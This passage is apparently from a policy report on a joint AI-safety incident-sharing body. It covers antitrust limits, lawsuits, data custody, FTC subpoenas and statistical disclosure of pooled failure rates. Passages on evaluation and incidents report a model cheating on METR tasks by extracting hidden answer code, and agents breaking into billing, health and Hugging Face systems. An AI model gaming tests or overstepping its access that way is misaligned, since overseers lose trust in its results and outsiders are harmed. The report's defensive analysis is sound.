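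Members can defend a restriction under Article 101(3) if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pool that sends out only technical warnings has a good case on all four conditions. The EU has an automatic exemption for joint research, but competitors lose it when their combined market share exceeds 25%, as the leading developers' share probably would. The Commission no longer clears agreements in advance, though it can give informal guidance on new questions.

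### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to pace their work on frontier models. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between them, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing. Two days later he said his company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

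On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected that the companies wanted both new safety rules and protection from antitrust law. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that large developers would use the two to keep out smaller ones. He is not against guidance in general, and according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, he complained that withdrawing the collaboration guidelines had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

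Two antitrust officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies can make their products safe without coordinating, and that the law already allows them to collaborate on safety when they have a legitimate reason.

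Stanley Woodward, who leads the division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that nobody had asked for one. He was also considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI, as Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the division's acting head, said that his staff monitored information-sharing among AI firms, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

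The companies seem to have expanded their request well beyond a waiver for certain conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

The case for some legal protection is reasonable. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from clearly beneficial joint testing and information sharing. Private plaintiffs can sue even if the agencies do not object, and the Frontier Model Forum needed about a year to prepare its sharing agreement, partly because of the legal work. An agency waiver would not fully solve this, because an agency can decline to sue but cannot create an exemption from the statute. Amodei's narrow waiver would have needed Congress,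 or an existing law such as the Defense Production Act, to stop private suits.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and asked the agencies for prompt business review letters that would reassure companies and set limits. Another preferred guidance because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can amend a law. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination, while a few thought existing law was enough. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise maintains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument about a waiver.

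The disagreement over a competition-law exemption is mainly about coordinating the pace of AI development. Critics of an exemption seem right about a body that studies test failures, since existing legal routes cover most of what it would do. The strongest reason for an exemption is to allow a coordinated slowdown, which the joint body should stay out of.

The panel still treated guidance as forthcoming when the Chamber published its views on 17 November. The Justice Department does not appear to have issued any guidance on AI safety by early December.

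### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, the day after Woodward's invitation, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages for themselves and other paying subscribers. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

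The plaintiffs rely on press reports and public statements, not leaked documents. They describe Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, so that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety risks. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the *Professional Engineers* ruling.

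The developers can answer that praising an essay is not the same as promising to act on it. Amodei called for several measures that one company can adopt alone, including outside evaluators. To win, the plaintiffs must show that there was an agreement, not just that several executives held the same opinion, and that subscribers got less for their money because of the agreement.

As far as public reports show, the case has not yet reached those questions. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This procedural ruling does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

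The suit matters to a joint body even though it isn't about testing data. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. If courts accept that argument, other companies may hesitate to ask for legal advice in public. The founders can reduce the danger by requesting a business review letter before they exchange anything and describing a plan that contains no promise about pace. Several of the defendants are also likely members, so plaintiffs might demand the body's minutes. The minutes should clearly show what members did and did not discuss.

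### A protocol for meetings and data

The following rules could go into the membership contract and accompany a request for a business review letter.

1. **Purpose.** The body collects and analyses data to find and repair safety faults. Members make no agreement about prices, output, research spending or the timing of any model.
2. **Admission.** Any developer that meets the published technical criteria and accepts the contract may join. The body gives written reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal.
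3. **Agenda.** The staff circulate a written agenda five working days before each meeting, after the body's antitrust lawyer has approved it. An urgent meeting may have a shorter notice period but still needs an agenda.
4. **People.** Members send safety and security engineers, not staff who set prices, plan releases or buy computing power. The body's own antitrust lawyer attends the whole meeting. Members' lawyers may come as well, but they do not replace her.
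5. **Barred topics.** Nobody discusses prices, customers, costs, pay or hiring, computing budgets, training schedules, release dates or the abilities of unreleased models. If an urgent warning requires a fact about an unreleased model, the lawyer approves the wording first.
6. **Data.** Members send records only to the custodian. The staff remove commercial details that the inquiry does not need and check every warning, draft and private comparison before it goes out. The lawyer keeps a log of what each member received and why.
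7. **Independent decisions.** Each member answers a recommendation separately and does not show its reply to the others before publication. It gives its own reasons. Nobody may threaten a member for declining, although the public can read its reply.
8. **Suppliers.** The body may report a fault in a contractor's test environment. Members do not discuss whether to stop using that contractor, because a joint refusal to deal could be an illegal boycott.
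9. **Minutes and breaches.** The staff record who attended, what they discussed and any objection. Side meetings on the body's business are not allowed. An outside lawyer checks the minutes and the data log once a year.

The rule on independent decisions limits how hard the body can push its members. A public register of replies is compatible with the rule because each company answers to its customers and the public rather than to its rivals. A contractual penalty for rejecting advice would be harder to defend, especially if the advice affected what members could sell. The body should request a new business review letter before adopting any such penalty.

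Suppose the four invented developers meet to discuss the old password that Birch's model found, and an engineer from Cedar says that Cedar will hold back its next model until the autumn. Under the protocol, the lawyer interrupts, records the remark and her objection, and reminds everyone not to pass the remark on to their product teams. The meeting can then return to the password. If Alder's engineer answers that Alder will wait too, the lawyer ends the meeting, and each company takes separate legal advice before the body meets again.

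## Holding members' data in confidence

Competition law limits what members may learn about one another. Members will also want to keep their records from attackers, plaintiffs, journalists and sometimes governments. A custodian can control how its staff use the records, but it can do much less when a court or regulator demands them.

### Four levels of access

The custodian should sort records by the harm a leak could cause. The examples below use an invented developer, Birch, whose model found an old test password and logged in to a real billing system.

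| Level | Who may read it | Example | How long the custodian keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | A published finding that test passwords can outlive the run that created them | Indefinitely |
| Members | Members' named security engineers and the custodian's staff | An urgent warning about those passwords, before everyone has fixed the fault | Five years |
| Staff | Named analysts working on one inquiry | Birch's transcript of the run | One year after the inquiry closes |
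| On site | Two named analysts, at the developer's premises | A run in which a model wrote a working attack on software that nobody has repaired | Only the analysts' notes, for one year |

The developer would propose a level for each record. Staff could tighten the level at once, but they would need the developer's agreement or an outside reviewer's ruling to relax it. Without the reviewer, a member could mark every embarrassing record "on site" and slow each inquiry.

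Some material should never leave the developer. This includes a model's weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. An analyst does not need the weights, since she can ask the developer to re-run a test. Detailed biological hazards, such as steps for making a pathogen more dangerous, should also stay with the developer. The custodian needs to know that a model answered a dangerous question correctly and how the tester checked the answer, but a qualified biologist can read the answer itself at the developer's site. Members should also withhold working passwords and the personal data of anyone whose systems a model entered.

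### From submission to deletion

Birch's transcript would go through these steps:

1. Birch replaces passwords, customers' names and the addresses of real systems with codes. It keeps the list that links the codes to the originals.
2. Birch computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and sends it with the encrypted transcript. The custodian can later prove that it holds what Birch sent.
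3. A member of staff confirms the level and removes identifying details that Birch missed. An expert may still recognise a model from its phrasing or the format of its commands, so staff should treat the transcript as identifiable even without Birch's name.
4. The custodian stores the transcript under its own encryption key. Two people must approve any use of the key.
5. An analyst applies for access and names the inquiry that needs the transcript. She reads it on a machine with no internet connection and cannot copy it elsewhere. Her access ends with the inquiry.
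6. The system logs each time someone opens, searches or exports the transcript. Birch can see these entries, and an outside auditor checks a sample every quarter.
7. Staff may use the transcript only to find and repair safety faults. Nobody may use it to train a model, improve a product or win customers from Birch.
8. When the retention period ends, the custodian destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups. It then erases the files and sends Birch a certificate with the hash, the date and the names of the two people responsible.

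Analysts cannot read millions of transcripts, so they will need AI to search them. An analyst who pasted Birch's transcript into Alder's commercial assistant would be sending one member's secrets to another. The custodian should instead run an openly released model on its own computers. Isolated hardware that runs agreed code without showing anyone the data could reduce the number of people who need access.

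The custodian could delete records a year after receiving them if no inquiry uses them. Developers will probably want a shorter period, but Anthropic did not find its January breach until August, so a custodian that deleted everything after six months would have lost the evidence.

### The people with access

Every analyst should sign a non-disclosure agreement that lasts at least five years and covers trade secrets for as long as they stay secret. The agreement must let her report a crime or a danger to the authorities. US trade-secret law already protects people who confidentially give a secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. Former AI company employees told British MPs that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls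 for an AI Safety and Security*. A custodian that copied those restrictions could discourage its own analysts in the same way.

Members will worry that an analyst could read their records and then join a rival. The usual answer is a cooling-off period, but California, where several frontier developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, even contracts signed elsewhere. Members also cannot safely agree not to hire the analyst, because the US Justice Department treats some no-hire agreements between employers as crimes.

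The custodian could instead require six months' notice, during which a departing analyst keeps her salary but loses all access. Developers replace their models so often that much of what she remembers would be out of date by the end of that period. Each member could also promise the custodian to keep any former analysts it hires off related work for their first year. These measures are imperfect, since an analyst could leave without serving her notice.

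An analyst who used to work for Alder should stay off inquiries involving Alder's records for two years. Staff should also disclose job offers and close relatives who work for members, and should not own shares in any member. The rule on shares will matter more as developers go public. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public. An analyst who knew about an unannounced breach at a listed company could commit a crime by trading on it.

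### Why a contract cannot guarantee secrecy

A confidentiality contract binds only the people who sign it. Either side in a lawsuit can still subpoena the custodian, demanding its records under threat of a court penalty. The custodian can ask the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, or to let only the requesting side's lawyers and experts see the records. The judge may agree, but a promise of confidentiality does not oblige her to.

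Such lawsuits are already under way. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. The attorneys general could seek evidence from anyone OpenAI had sent it to.

Plaintiffs can usually demand a developer's original records from the developer itself, so pooling those records adds less risk than the custodian's own analysis does. If the custodian's staff wrote that Birch had the weakest safeguards of four developers, a plaintiff suing Birch would want that comparison, and it would exist only in the custodian's files.

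Disclosure can also end a trade secret's legal protection, which lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing the secret under a strict contract normally counts as a reasonable step. But if a leak makes a method for drawing out a model's abilities widely known, the developer may lose that protection even if it wins damages from whoever leaked the method.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

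An independent evaluator can quickly come under investigation. METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in in August, and on 30 September an FTC official confirmed an investigation that covered leading AI developers and METR. According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), the agency expected to demand information in the coming weeks.

The FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Infobae. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which also reported, citing Axios, that third-party organisations would receive theirs later (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI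 companies had received similar demands but gave no details.

These reports confirm that the investigation includes METR, but they do not show that the FTC has demanded METR's records. The investigation also does not mean that the FTC has accused METR or either developer of breaking the law.

A joint body's custodian would be an even more useful target than METR because it would hold several companies' records in one place. Run records can also help determine who is to blame. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has argued that companies must be held responsible for harm their chatbots cause, and that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own.

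An organisation that receives an FTC demand can ask the agency to limit or withdraw it, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce it. The agency generally must not make public the confidential business records it collects, but it can share them with other law enforcement agencies and cannot withhold them from Congress.

A legal demand for records also interrupts deletion. In another inquiry, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and pay. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* advised them to immediately preserve chats, shared documents and AI tool logs. If the custodian kept deleting records on schedule after such an order, it could be destroying evidence. The membership contract should therefore require the custodian to suspend deletion of any record that a legal demand covers and to tell the member why.

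The contract should also require the custodian to tell a member within one business day of receiving a demand for that member's data, unless the law forbids it, so that the member can object. The custodian should hand over no more than the law requires and publish the number of demands it receives each year.

### What changes when a government is the host

If a government agency hosts the body, it also faces public-records requests and questions from legislators. The release of officials' emails about an incident may embarrass a developer even if the agency can keep the technical report secret.

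In Australia, for example, a minister released almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages in November, at a senator's request, about an OpenAI agent's break-in to a government health data portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes staffers worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. ABC News had already obtained the email in which OpenAI reported it. The public learned useful facts about both OpenAI's delay and the government's, but a developer considering whether to describe a near miss to an official would also learn that its account could become public.

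Public-records law usually doesn't cover a private custodian, but it may cover any copy the custodian sends to an agency. Government observers should therefore read sensitive drafts on the custodian's computers and not take copies.

### What three US laws protect

| Law or programme | What it protects | From whom | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-safety law of 2005 | Reports and analysis that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations | Courts, regulators, people suing a hospital, public-records requests | Ordinary medical records, some evidence of crimes, reports that other laws require |
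| Protections for voluntary aviation reports | Safety information that airlines and their staff submit voluntarily | Mainly public-records requests and FAA penalties | Accidents, crimes, disclosures the FAA needs to fix a hazard, sometimes lawsuits |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical signs of cyber threats, and defences against them | Public-records requests, antitrust claims, some other lawsuits, some regulatory uses | Non-cyber information, sharing that breaks the law's conditions |

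The patient-safety law is the strongest model for a joint body because it protects analysis as well as raw reports. But in a criminal case, a judge can release the protected material after reading it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime that the prosecution could not reasonably get elsewhere. An employee who claims her hospital punished her for reporting a problem may also be able to use it.

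Mandatory reporting weakens this protection. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the federal law to withhold incident records that Florida required it to keep. AI developers may face the same problem, since states now require incident reports. They should keep a factual file for the authorities and send their analysis to the joint body separately.

Aviation's protections do more to stop the FAA from using reports to impose penalties than to keep those reports out of lawsuits against airlines. In a case about a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal judge recognised a limited privilege for pilots' voluntary reports. In 2008 another federal judge refused to recognise one in a case about a crash in Lexington, Kentucky. An AI law that protected developers only from regulators would similarly leave their data without reliable protection in lawsuits.

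The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already covers some of what AI developers might share. Besides the antitrust exemption, Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists protection from public-records disclosure and notes that sharing information does not forfeit trade-secret protection or legal privilege. Perkins Coie also says federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity, although the statute allows a few other uses, such as responding to a threat of death or serious injury.

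Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* stresses that a company must share qualifying information in the way the statute requires. A signature identifying the malicious software package that Mythos 5 published would probably qualify, but a transcript showing how the model persuaded itself that its victims were imaginary probably would not. The act also preserves existing legal privileges but does not create a general one, so a plaintiff could still subpoena a report from the custodian.

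The act is in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act's original ten-year term ended, and it lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second lapse, the president signed a retroactive extension to 30 September |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it to 11 December |

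The February extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains, but companies could not have known that when they decided whether to share during the lapses. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a longer extension largely to Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to address his concerns about free speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035. A July vote to begin Senate debate on the defence bill failed 50–46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

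A joint body should not rely on legal protection that may lapse within days. Its contract could bar members from sending records that need the act's protection whenever the act has lapsed, while still allowing urgent warnings.

### What Australia has proposed for companies that report

Australia is considering a narrower protection that would limit how officials can use a report but would not make it secret. Before the government's November announcement, a parliamentary committee had recommended expanding "limited use protections" for information that frontier developers disclose voluntarily. Piper Alderman notes that the government left these protections out of the announcement but agreed to explore something similar. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, press coverage carried by HeadTopics, went further, reporting that companies that report on time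 were expected to receive some protection from penalties.

The committee's final report is more specific. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), when the law requires a company to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise the company. They could still investigate independently and impose penalties. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company could not avoid punishment simply by confessing first. But it remains a recommendation, and it covers only reports to authorities. Legislators would have to name a private joint body to protect what its members send it.

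### Reports that the law requires

Confidentiality must never delay a report that the law requires. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Each member should file its own reports, since it knows what happened and is legally responsible for reporting it. Staff should tell members that a warning from the joint body might start a new reporting deadline, because a developer that reads the warning may discover an incident of its own.

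The federal position is less clear. The October guidance asked developers to report voluntarily, but according to Infobae, a federal task force has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Ferguson, whose agency is investigating the companies, co-chairs the task force. Developers may therefore write these reports more defensively than they would for a body that cannot punish them.

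The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law adds that the gap includes near misses. If Parliament makes reporting mandatory, British developers would have to tell the authorities about the events they may be most reluctant to disclose.

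### When the body must warn others

The custodian may learn of a danger to people who have never heard of the joint body. The membership contract could include this rule:

> If staff have credible evidence that a fault has exposed an outsider's systems or data, or could soon cause death or serious injury, the body must make sure the people at risk know. The member responsible has 24 hours to warn them. If it does not, the director must do so. If waiting could lead to deaths, the director must warn them at once.

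The warning should describe the danger and how to reduce it, without including a working attack. It should name the member only if the people at risk need the name to protect themselves. The director would record her reasons, and the independent members would review them within a week. No member could veto a warning or punish the director for one she gave in good faith.

The Australian breach shows why the rule must also cover how warnings are delivered. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the agency responsible until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the agency did not tell the national cyber security centre until 15 September. The director should telephone a named security official,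 ask for confirmation and, if none comes within 12 hours, call the country's cyber security agency.

If OpenAI had belonged to a joint body with a seven-day deadline for incident reports, the custodian would have received the report by 19 August. The agency would have known a day later, three weeks before OpenAI's email. Even that is slow when an incident endangers outsiders, so the contract should set a one-day deadline for such incidents.

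Psychotherapists have a comparable duty in many US states. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows a patient is dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking confidentiality. Many therapists feared that patients would stop confiding in them. The economist Griffin Edwards later estimated that homicides rose by about 5% in states that made the duty mandatory, possibly because patients confided less. His estimate is too uncertain to be conclusive, but it is a reason to limit the joint body's rule to serious and specific dangers.

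### Whether confidentiality hides misconduct

Critics can reasonably object that a developer might send the custodian evidence of its own negligence and then claim that the evidence is confidential. The nuclear industry can answer that a public regulator also inspects it, but frontier developers cannot.

The contract can prevent the worst abuses. It should protect only the custodian's copy and analysis, leaving the developer's original records open to any court or regulator entitled to them. The custodian's staff should have to report a member to the authorities if they find it has falsified records or concealed a crime. Members' employees should be able to contact the custodian directly, and retaliation against them should be grounds for expulsion.

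Even with these safeguards, the public would learn little about individual companies. A developer that was careless, but broke no law and put no one in immediate danger, could keep its name out of the joint body's reports. This anonymity benefits members, and the public has to accept it in exchange for records it might otherwise never benefit from. The exchange is worthwhile only if members send records that reveal serious failures.

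### Signs that confidentiality is failing

Leaks are the most obvious sign of a breach of confidence. The custodian can word each member's copy of a warning slightly differently, so that a passage printed in a newspaper can be traced to the copy it came from. The access log may show that an analyst opened files she did not need for her inquiry. A member might also complain that a rival's product suddenly uses a technique that appeared only in the member's confidential records. That is weak evidence by itself, because rivals often discover similar methods independently.

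Members may also lose trust without any leak. Staff should watch for these changes:

- members report faults that they have already fixed and published, but few near misses
- lawyers write the reports, and engineers answer questions only by telephone
- members black out more of each transcript or mark more records "on site"
- the time between finding an incident and reporting it grows
- staff first learn of members' incidents from the press.

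The custodian can measure the last of these each year:

early-notice rate = incidents members reported before they became public ÷ all members' incidents that became public

If eight incidents became public and members had reported only three of them beforehand, the reporting rate would be 37.5%. A low rate could mean that members withheld reports or that they had not known about the incidents, so staff should check when each developer found out. If members had known about most of the other five, the custodian should ask those members privately what they feared would happen to the records.

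## Analysing and publishing results when there are few members

A custodian can expose a member by publishing an average, even if it keeps every record secret. If three of four members share their figures with each other, they can multiply the average by four and subtract their own figures to find the fourth member's. Before addressing this risk, the custodian's analysts have to check that the members' figures measure the same thing.

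### Why a score depends on the set-up

ARC Prize runs a benchmark of simple games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark with two harnesses, which are the programs that show the model each game and carry out its moves. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

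The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort allowed | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
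| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores came from different effort settings. At the same setting, changing the harness moved the score by at least 36 points, and by about 80 at low effort.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and a summary of older moves. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra found a difference in the same direction.

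The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter harness is better for finding out what a model can do with the tools its maker supplies. The Provider Adapter result matters more when testing for a dangerous ability, because an attacker will use the best set-up available. A joint body should ask for both results if members have the resources for the extra runs.

Scoring rules can matter just as much. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts.

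| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these three figures a robust measurement. But they all came from the same runs, so anyone with the outcome of each run could recalculate the result under a different rule, which is impossible with only the headline figure. The custodian should therefore collect the outcome of every run, not just a summary.

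METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. So two developers with identical models could report different failure rates because one stated the rules more clearly.

A model may also have seen the questions before the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

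### What each submission must include

These cases suggest a minimum list of details for every set of results:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the harness, including what the model could remember, which tools it had and whether it could reach the internet
- the reasoning effort, the limits on time and cost, and the number of attempts per task
- the full wording of the prompts and tasks
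- the number of trials the developer started, finished and excluded, with a reason for each exclusion
- how many trials repeated the same scenario
- the definition of failure, who or what applied it, and how they treated cheating
- any sign that the model had seen the questions or recognised that it was in a test
- the date, the contractor and the version of the test environment.

If a submission lacks some of these details, the staff can still study its failures, but they should leave its failure rate out of any comparison.

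Results also go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend listing the assumptions behind each audit finding and having the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A custodian could treat a failure rate the same way and withdraw it from comparisons once the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

### What four developers can learn from one average

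Suppose the four invented developers solve the comparability problem. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each run 1,000 trials of the same test under the same conditions. A trial is a failure if the model breaks the test's rules. The custodian publishes only the pooled rate:

pooled rate = (12 + 30 + 8 + 50) ÷ 4,000 = 2.5%

Each developer knows its own count, so it can subtract that from the total of 100.

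| Developer | Failures | Own rate | Average rate it can calculate for the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12 | 1.2% | 2.93% |
| Birch | 30 | 3.0% | 2.33% |
| Cedar | 8 | 0.8% | 3.07% |
| Dogwood | 50 | 5.0% | 1.67% |

Dogwood discovers that its rate is three times the others' average. It can also tell that no rival did worse, because the other three had only 50 failures between them. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* calls a contributor who uses its own figure this way an "internal attacker". Dogwood need not intend harm, since it could do the sum in seconds out of curiosity.

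Other information makes the calculation more precise. If Birch and Dogwood shared their counts with each other, they would know that Alder and Cedar had 20 failures between them. Developers also publish some test results when they release a model. If Alder, Birch and Cedar published their counts, any reader could subtract them from the custodian's total and find Dogwood's. The custodian could not prevent this after publishing the total.

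A new member is even easier to identify. Suppose a fifth developer, Elm, joins with 1,000 trials and 40 failures. The custodian updates the pooled rate to 140 ÷ 5,000, or 2.8%. Anyone who kept the old figure can now calculate:

(2.8% × 5,000) − (2.5% × 4,000) = 140 − 100 = 40

This is differencing, which means recovering one contributor's figure by subtracting one published total from another. Rounding to one decimal place would barely help Elm, because a reader could still work out that it had between about 36 and 44 failures. If the custodian rounded to whole percentages, both totals would appear as 3%, and Elm could have had anything from 0 to 74 failures. But rounding that much would also hide most real changes.

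The custodian can reduce the problem by publishing once a year, using new trials from every member. The difference between two years' results would then include every member's changes as well as Elm's arrival. The custodian could also wait until at least three newcomers have joined before adding them to a running total, because if only Elm and one other developer were added, each could work out the other's count.

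Breaking the results into groups creates the same risk. Suppose Dogwood is the only member that releases its models openly. If the custodian publishes 100 failures overall and 50 for closed developers, readers can subtract to find Dogwood's 50, even if the row for open developers is blank. To prevent this, the custodian would have to withhold another figure. *Statistical Disclosure Control* calls this complementary suppression.

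### Rules for deciding what to publish

Statistical agencies have long faced this problem with surveys of businesses and commonly use two rules. A minimum-contributor rule blocks any statistic that rests on too few contributors. A dominance rule blocks one if one or a few contributors supply too much of the total. *Producing Safe Tables* explains that the largest contributors could otherwise estimate everyone else's figures fairly precisely.

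A published total needs at least three contributors to protect them from one another, because with only two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Ritchie, in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, reports that ten is a common minimum and that five and twenty are also popular, but calls these higher thresholds "entirely subjective".

Two sets of limits from US competition law give opposite answers for the four developers.

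| Source of the limits | Fewest contributors | Largest share from one | Four developers | With Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former federal safety zone | 5 | 25% | Fail | Fail if the share means failures |
| Proposed Agri Stats settlement (2026) | 3 | 70% | Pass | Pass |

The former safety zone in the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Provider Participation in Exchanges of Price and Cost Information* would exclude a group of four developers because it is too small. Dogwood supplied exactly 25% of the trials, which is within the zone's 25% limit, but 50% of the failures, which is over it. The body should apply its dominance rule to failures, because a rival would want to recover the failure count. After Elm joined, Dogwood would still account for 50 of the 140 failures, or 36%.

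The other limits come from a case against Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sold them reports. Maniscalco, Dang and Stargard explain in *What the DOJ Agri Stats Settlement Means for Healthcare Information Exchanges* that these limits apply to reports covering at least half of US sales. The settlement would also stop the company from publishing lists of participants, rankings of competitors, or any indication of how many contributors a figure is based on.

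Dogwood could still do its subtraction if the results passed the looser test. The government's complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026) names about twenty chicken processors and describes "loosely anonymized" reports that let processors forecast their competitors' plans. If recipients could learn that much about an industry with twenty companies, four AI developers should expect less protection from the same limits. An AI body's membership will be public, so it can't hide who contributed. It should also disclose how many trials it analysed, because readers need that number to interpret a rate.

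Some agencies instead ask how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure. Birch knows the total of 100 and its own 30 failures, so it can work out that Dogwood had at most 70, which is 40% above the true number. An agency that required such estimates to be off by at least 10% would let the custodian publish the total, but Dogwood could still use it to see how it compares with the other members.

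With four members, the body should not publish a pooled failure rate unless all of them agree, knowing what each member can calculate from it. With five or more, it could require that no member supply more than half the failures. A 25% limit would be too strict for such a small group, because five developers could meet it only if their failure counts were close together. The members could also all agree to publish named results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after testing each other's models in 2025. If only Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed, the body would have to withhold the total, because readers could subtract the three published results from it to find Dogwood's.

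### What pooling adds to the evidence

The statistical gain from pooling is clearest when nobody has seen a failure. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time. For large *n*, this gives a simple rule:

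95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

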